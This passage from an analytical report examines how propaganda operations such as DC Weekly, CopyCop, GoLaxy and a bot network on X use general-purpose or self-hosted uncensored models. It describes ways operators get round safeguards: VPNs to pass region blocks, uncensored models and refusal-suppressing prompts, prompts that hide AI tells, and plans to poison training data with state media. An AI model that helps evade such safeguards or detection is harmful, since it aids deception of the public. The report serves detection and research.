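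Text quality did matter for the articles. Darren Linvill, who co-directs a media forensics centre at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had given the Iranians language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, and that a similar operation would have struggled to do this a few years ago. A general-purpose model was good enough to satisfy those editors. How much a purpose-built model could add depends on how many pitches the editors rejected.

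### Why operators accept a monitored service

In its reports of February, June and August 2026, OpenAI describes no operator that had fine-tuned a model. This seems hard to reconcile with Musser's prediction that a tuned, self-hosted model becomes cheaper than a monitored one after about 130,000 outputs.

Some operations were too small to pass the threshold. Bogus Bylines needed fifteen months to place its articles. Others could pass it quickly. Trolling Stone, which defended an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina, had instructions for each fake account to post 20 times a day. At that rate, a hundred accounts would produce 130,000 posts in about nine weeks.

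The threshold also depends heavily on bans. Musser assumed one detection per thousand outputs. With tuning at $600, that implies each detection costs the operator about $5, or roughly an hour of work. If detections are ten times rarer, the threshold rises to 1.3 million outputs. But a detection costs far more than $5 if it exposes the whole operation. At $500 per detection, tuning would pay for itself after only 1,200 outputs. OpenAI's investigation of the Burke Institute, for example, began with a few AI-generated posts and ended with a public description of the entire front. Brandt's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* reports that Meta then disrupted related activity on Facebook and Instagram.

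Operators who worried about exposure on that scale would have stopped using ChatGPT by now. Those who still use it may underestimate the risk, or exposure may not hurt the people typing the prompts. Contractors seem to have run several of these operations, including Bogus Bylines and part of Trolling Stone. A contractor with a daily quota may care more about meeting it than about keeping a client's secrets. Linvill described the Dark Clark users as "underlings" looking for a shortcut.

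ChatGPT is also convenient for someone in that position because it requires no server and little technical skill. OpenAI blocks access from Russia and China, but users can get around the block with a virtual private network, which disguises their location. Some of these people may find it hard to run a model privately. In a separate case in OpenAI's February report, a user who was probably in China and may have been trying to recruit American officials asked for simple, step-by-step help installing a face-swapping program.

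Good English is another attraction. The Burke Institute's operators told ChatGPT to hide any sign that they were Russian, and Brandt observes that the campaign avoided the language mistakes that used to give such efforts away. But an article on the institute's website, which did not come from OpenAI's models, called Germany's former "traffic-light" government "the Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for a traffic light. To avoid such mistakes, a propagandist needs a model fluent in many languages, as general-purpose chatbots already are.

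Some operators used prompts, rather than fine-tuning, to make their text look less like a chatbot's. The No Bell user asked ChatGPT to write like a human journalist and sometimes to avoid em-dashes, which many readers associate with AI. The method was crude, and one Ghanaian site published an article in which someone had deleted the dashes and left garbled sentences. But it cost nothing, and African news sites kept publishing the articles.

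The cost model also covers only posts, but much of the work in these cases was administrative. Operators asked ChatGPT to extract usernames, format spreadsheets, write code for automatic logins, translate instructions from managers and polish progress reports. A model trained on the operation's own propaganda would be no better at these tasks and might well be worse. An operation could therefore save money by fine-tuning a model to write its posts and still use ChatGPT for administrative work.

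### What OpenAI cannot see

These cases cannot show what share of propagandists use general-purpose chatbots, because OpenAI sees only its own users and reports only those it catches. An operator with a private model would never appear in its records. Careful ChatGPT users are also less likely to be caught than careless ones, which may make propagandists look more amateurish than they are. Linvill, quoted in The Executive Brief's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts stoked US data-centre backlash over electricity prices*, questioned whether China would use OpenAI at all if it were serious about influencing the data centre debate. OpenAI says it cannot tell why the campaign's operators chose an American model.

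Some users also move between services. The No Bell user asked ChatGPT to write image prompts for Google's Gemini and to modify a picture that Gemini had apparently made. OpenAI could see only the work done in ChatGPT.

Low reach is also weak evidence about the quality of the text. Most of the unsuccessful campaigns posted from new accounts with few followers, where even excellent writing would have found few readers. Platforms may also have removed posts before anyone counted the views. OpenAI has a commercial interest in finding that its product made little difference, although its Category 4 and 5 ratings suggest it does not always understate an operation's reach.

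When a chatbot refuses to help with an operation, its developer may not learn whether the operation went ahead. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who soon afterwards became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without its help. OpenAI might not have learned this if the user had not returned. Other reports from the user mentioned Chinese models running on local machines. The campaign did badly, as its most-watched YouTube video had four views by late November, and the user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of its accounts within days.

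## Operators that run their own models

Outside investigators studying self-hosted models have to rely on what operators publish and on their mistakes. They have learned most about CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news websites that researchers also call Storm-1516. The network's first known AI text came from an OpenAI model. Its operators seem to have later switched to free models on their own servers, and one of them has talked about training a model on Russian state news.

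### DC Weekly before and after AI

DC Weekly, a website linked to the network, posed as an American news outlet with invented journalists. Until September 2023, it copied articles from other sites, mostly the Russian state broadcaster RT and the American site The Gateway Pundit, changing little except the name of the source. On 20 September its articles began to use original wording, and one that day carried a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.

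Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, used the switch as a natural experiment. They had downloaded nearly everything on the site before the BBC exposed it that December, and they analysed 22,889 articles from April to November. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier months beforehand. They left out the two slow months just before the switch because including them would have exaggerated the gain. They could not rule out that something else, such as staffing, changed at the same time.

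The operators slanted articles by prompting the model. It sometimes added notes about its instructions, including one saying that the article "favors Republicans and Trump while portraying Democrats and Biden in a negative light". The operators also had the model score news stories for importance, presumably to help choose which ones to rewrite. They could now take articles from Fox News and add cynicism themselves, or have the model translate Russian state media.

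Wack and colleagues also report that the articles became more varied. They measured this by the average entropy of each article's mix of topics, which rose from 0.29 to 0.45. This means that a typical article mixed more topics, but the site as a whole didn't necessarily cover more.

To test persuasion, the researchers showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten after. Both sets substantially increased agreement with the articles' main claims. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Readers found the site about equally credible in both periods (p = 0.513).

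This is a good result for a general-purpose model, because professional partisan outlets, not the operators, wrote the older articles. Musser's cost model doesn't fit this case well, because it compares AI with paid writers. Copying an article costs almost nothing, so DC Weekly had few writers' wages to save. Using AI gave it control over the slant and text that a web search could not trace to its source.

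DC Weekly's purpose was to launder more than a dozen invented stories, largely about Ukrainian corruption, and the rewritten articles were mostly filler around them. One invented story claimed that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated it on social media.

### CopyCop's move to its own servers

Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) reports that the network added over 300 websites between January and September 2025. The cybersecurity company thinks John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely runs the sites. He has support from the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organisation, and from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The Washington Post and the US Treasury had already reported that the GRU paid for his AI servers.

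Much of the other evidence for self-hosting comes from Dougan himself. In a June 2025 television interview with French media, he said he used his own models instead of a commercial service. The footage showed a script that restarted Ollama, a program for running models locally. A domain tied to him had also hosted a login page for Open WebUI, software that provides a chat window for a model. Open WebUI can also connect to commercial services, so the page alone proves little. Dougan's account is not fully reliable either, since Recorded Future describes a history of trolling the people who investigate him. But the script, the login page and the reports about GRU money all suggest that he hosts his own models.

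The identity of the model is much less certain. In February 2025, a CopyCop site published an article that included a message from the model giving January 2023 as its knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data end. Dougan had mentioned an uncensored version of Meta's Llama at a roundtable in Moscow the month before, so Recorded Future looked for a Llama model with a similar cutoff. It chose the 8-billion-parameter version, whose cutoff it gives as March 2023, and then named the two most popular uncensored versions on public download sites, one of them from the Dolphin series.

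Each step in this inference is weak. The dates are two months apart, models often misstate their own cutoff, and an operator might not choose the most popular download. Recorded Future also calls the base model Llama 3 in some places and Llama 3.1 in others. It describes self-hosting as "very likely", but its wording for the two named models varies between "likely" and "potentially", and "potentially" seems more accurate.

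At the same roundtable, Dougan complained that there were "no very good models for AI to amplify Russian news" and blamed Western bias. He said he had asked TASS, the Russian state news agency, for access to its articles so that he could fine-tune Western models on them. He would then have moved from an uncensored model to one tuned on Russian state narratives. Recorded Future does not report that TASS agreed or that Dougan tuned anything, so the evidence shows only that he hosted his own model and intended to tune one.

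Fine-tuning on TASS would probably change a model's slant. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics trained an open-weight model further on scripted Chinese state news and found that its answers became more favourable to China. It is less clear what Dougan would gain, since DC Weekly already got the slant it wanted with a prompt. A tuned model might need shorter instructions and add fewer awkward notes about those instructions to its output. Tuning on news articles would not teach a model to persuade in the way that Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model did, because the articles don't show which arguments changed readers' minds.

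Dougan has also described another plan, to fill the web with pro-Russian text so that other companies' models absorb it. The NYU researchers found that models can absorb state media in this way. More than 3.1 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, a public training dataset, matched state-coordinated news, and commercial models could reproduce distinctive phrases from that news. If Dougan's plan worked, a propagandist would have less need for a bespoke model, because the general-purpose models people already use would repeat some of the message.

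### Uncensored models and visible mistakes

Recorded Future warns that removing a model's refusals can make it follow instructions less reliably. CopyCop's operators seem to have struggled to get text in the structured format their software needed. In June 2025, one of their sites, Silver City News, published an "exclusive" about Russian plans to retaliate against Ukraine. The article ended with a note from the model describing its rewrite as clear, concise and objective.

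Uncensoring may not have caused all of these mistakes. DC Weekly published the same kind of note in 2023, when it was using an OpenAI model. If CopyCop uses a model with only 8 billion parameters, that model would make more mistakes than a large commercial one even without uncensoring. A person who read each article before publication would have caught the notes from either model. In Musser's terms, uncensoring may have lowered the usable-output rate, but the mistakes became public because the operators also published the unusable outputs.

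Self-hosting does not seem to have made CopyCop much more successful. Recorded Future lists open-weight models among several "marginal" improvements to the network's methods, alongside a way of mirroring one site on another. The models probably did help the network publish in new languages, including Turkish and Swahili.

CopyCop's reach comes mainly from targeted fabrications. Recorded Future says that these stories routinely reach Categories 3 and 4 on the Breakout Scale, and have reached Category 5. The Center for Geopolitical Expertise and sometimes Dougan himself probably prepare them, often with deepfake videos or forged documents, and pro-Russian influencers then spread them. In June 2025, for example, a website posing as Armenia's Green Party accused a French nuclear company of plotting to bury waste in an Armenian national park. The "French media reports" it cited were an article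 on another CopyCop site, and known CopyCop amplifiers shared the story.

AI-written articles make such sites look like working news outlets until the operators need them. Of 35 American-themed sites that Recorded Future found in April 2025, 29 had only republished rewritten news. Only the other six had carried an original CopyCop story or been mentioned on social media. Another Russian network, Portal Kombat, probably produces more content than CopyCop, but Recorded Future credits CopyCop with the stories that consistently reach a wider audience. Better filler articles might make a fake outlet more convincing to someone who checks it, but the operators would still need the influencers.

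### Bots, personas and police teams

Other operations have moved away from American chatbots or combined a general-purpose model with specialised software. None provides good evidence of a model trained for influence.

| Operation | Model | Who seems to run the model | Evidence of training for influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DC Weekly, 2023 | An OpenAI model | OpenAI | None |
| Bot network on X, 2024 | An OpenAI model, then Dolphin | Unclear after the switch | None |
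| CopyCop, 2025 | Probably an uncensored Llama | Very likely the operators | A stated plan |
| GoLaxy, 2025 | DeepSeek | Unclear | Unclear |
| Chinese police teams, 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 | The teams, by their own account | None |

A bot network on X is the clearest example of an operator replacing a hosted model with an uncensored one. Linvill and Warren (2024), in *Digital Yard Signs*, identified at least 686 accounts in the network, which posed as American conservatives and replied to other people's posts. In May 2024, one of them told a US senator that it was an AI language model trained by OpenAI. In June, the accounts began signing their posts as Dolphin, an uncensored model. They also leaked parts of a prompt that Dolphin's creator had published to discourage refusals.

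Linvill and Warren do not say which version of Dolphin the network used, and the web pages they cite describe versions built on models from the French company Mistral, not on Llama. The leaked text also does not show where the model ran. Companies rent out access to open-weight models, so the operator may have switched from one hosted service to another. Dolphin's makers had tuned it to comply with requests, not to persuade, but it still sometimes refused to write a tweet.

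The network posted much more after mid-June, about when it switched to Dolphin. The new model may have made this easier, but the first presidential debate was also approaching, and the operator may simply have wanted more posts. The accounts made over 130,000 posts in total, which is Musser's break-even point for a $600 tuned model. The operator did not need to spend the $600, because Dolphin was free to download.

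By mid-September, the posts had received 5,584 likes and reposts, or about one for every 23 posts. A typical post got several dozen views, mostly from people reading the conversation it replied to. Linvill told Axios, in *AI is already making it easier to spread election lies* (2024), that AI-powered posts alone were unlikely to sway many voters that year. The network backed the losing candidate in both Republican primaries it targeted, but those losses are weak evidence about its effect because nobody knows how the candidates would have done without it.

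GoLaxy, a Beijing company with roots in the Chinese Academy of Sciences, looks more like a builder of custom propaganda technology. Vanderbilt University researchers Brett Goldstein (not the lead author of the 2023 report) and Benson released an archive of its leaked internal papers in *The GoLaxy Documents*. *The GoLaxy papers*, an article in The Record, a news site owned by Recorded Future, describes 399 pages that include profiles of 2,000 American public figures and plans for AI personas tailored to individual targets. GoLaxy denied the allegations.

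GoLaxy calls its product the Smart Propaganda System, or GoPro, and much of it has nothing to do with writing. In one document, the company describes collecting material from 8 million sources and picking out some 3,000 key participants from 9.66 million Twitter users. It also says that China's Ministry of State Security and military units were already using parts of the system. The document refers to Hong Kong's 2020 national security law as recent, which dates it to at least two years before ChatGPT came out, so GoLaxy seems to have built the monitoring and targeting first and added a modern language model later.

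That model is DeepSeek, a Chinese general-purpose model. An essay in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) links GoLaxy's public platform to DeepSeek-R1 and to supercomputers from Sugon, a GoLaxy investor. GoLaxy may therefore run the model itself, but these links do not prove it. The personas use profiles of their targets, so the personalisation comes from data and prompts. In the British experiments, personalisation added less than half a point on average.

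*Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026), a study of Chinese firms that monitor and manipulate public opinion, offers the closest hint of bespoke training. Ohlberg writes that these firms either put models like DeepSeek-R1 directly into their products or use them as the basis for proprietary models, but she does not say what the proprietary models are trained to do. A firm might tune one only to summarise complaints for a local government, which is the industry's main business, and never use it to persuade anyone.

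Reports of GoLaxy's progress also differ. The Record calls the persona army "already operational", while Ohlberg says that fully autonomous systems seem to be mostly in testing and that the accounts in GoLaxy's files do not yet appear to run sophisticated campaigns. Her version is more believable because the same documents that advertise the technology also show that GoLaxy lacked money and struggled to create fake personas on Facebook. To avoid detection, each persona had to post at plausible hours from one device with a stable internet address, which made it expensive to add more. A more persuasive model would not solve any of these problems, but the model's fluency does matter because these firms, according to Ohlberg, have trouble finding staff with good foreign-language skills.

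The police evidence comes from the ChatGPT user who tried to plan the campaign against Sanae Takaichi. In a monthly report, the user claimed that teams in one Chinese province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and YOLOv8, an image-recognition model. OpenAI could not confirm this. According to the user's reports, AI was useful for monitoring, profiling, translation and internal paperwork as well as for content, but the province still had 300 human operators. One update listed more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 got over 300 shares or comments. If the claims are true, police ran general-purpose models locally, with no sign that they had tuned them.

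### A bespoke model that nobody notices

Almost all of this evidence exists because operators were careless. DC Weekly and the bot network published their models' notes, Dougan gave interviews, and GoLaxy failed to keep its documents private. The evidence therefore overrepresents careless operators, as OpenAI's reports do, and they are also the least likely to have trained a good model.

A competent bespoke model would leave fewer clues, because fine-tuning on finished articles can teach a model to output only the article, without a refusal or a note about its instructions. Wack and colleagues expect later uses of AI to be harder to track for the more general reason that models keep improving. But clean text is not evidence of a bespoke model, since an operator could also get it by using a better general-purpose model or a short program that deletes the notes.

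Even a leaked message may not show whether an operator tuned a model or only prompted it. A Llama model tuned on TASS articles would probably still output the original Llama's knowledge cutoff, so the message on CopyCop's site is compatible with Dougan having carried out his plan. The slant of the articles isn't conclusive either, because a prompt can produce the same slant. Investigators would need the model's files, its training data or a credible account from someone who worked on it.

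Purchasing records could help, and Ohlberg used them to study the Chinese industry. They are most informative about hospitals, universities and local governments. Military and intelligence units have more reason to pay for a model trained to persuade foreigners, but they typically do not publish detailed purchasing records.
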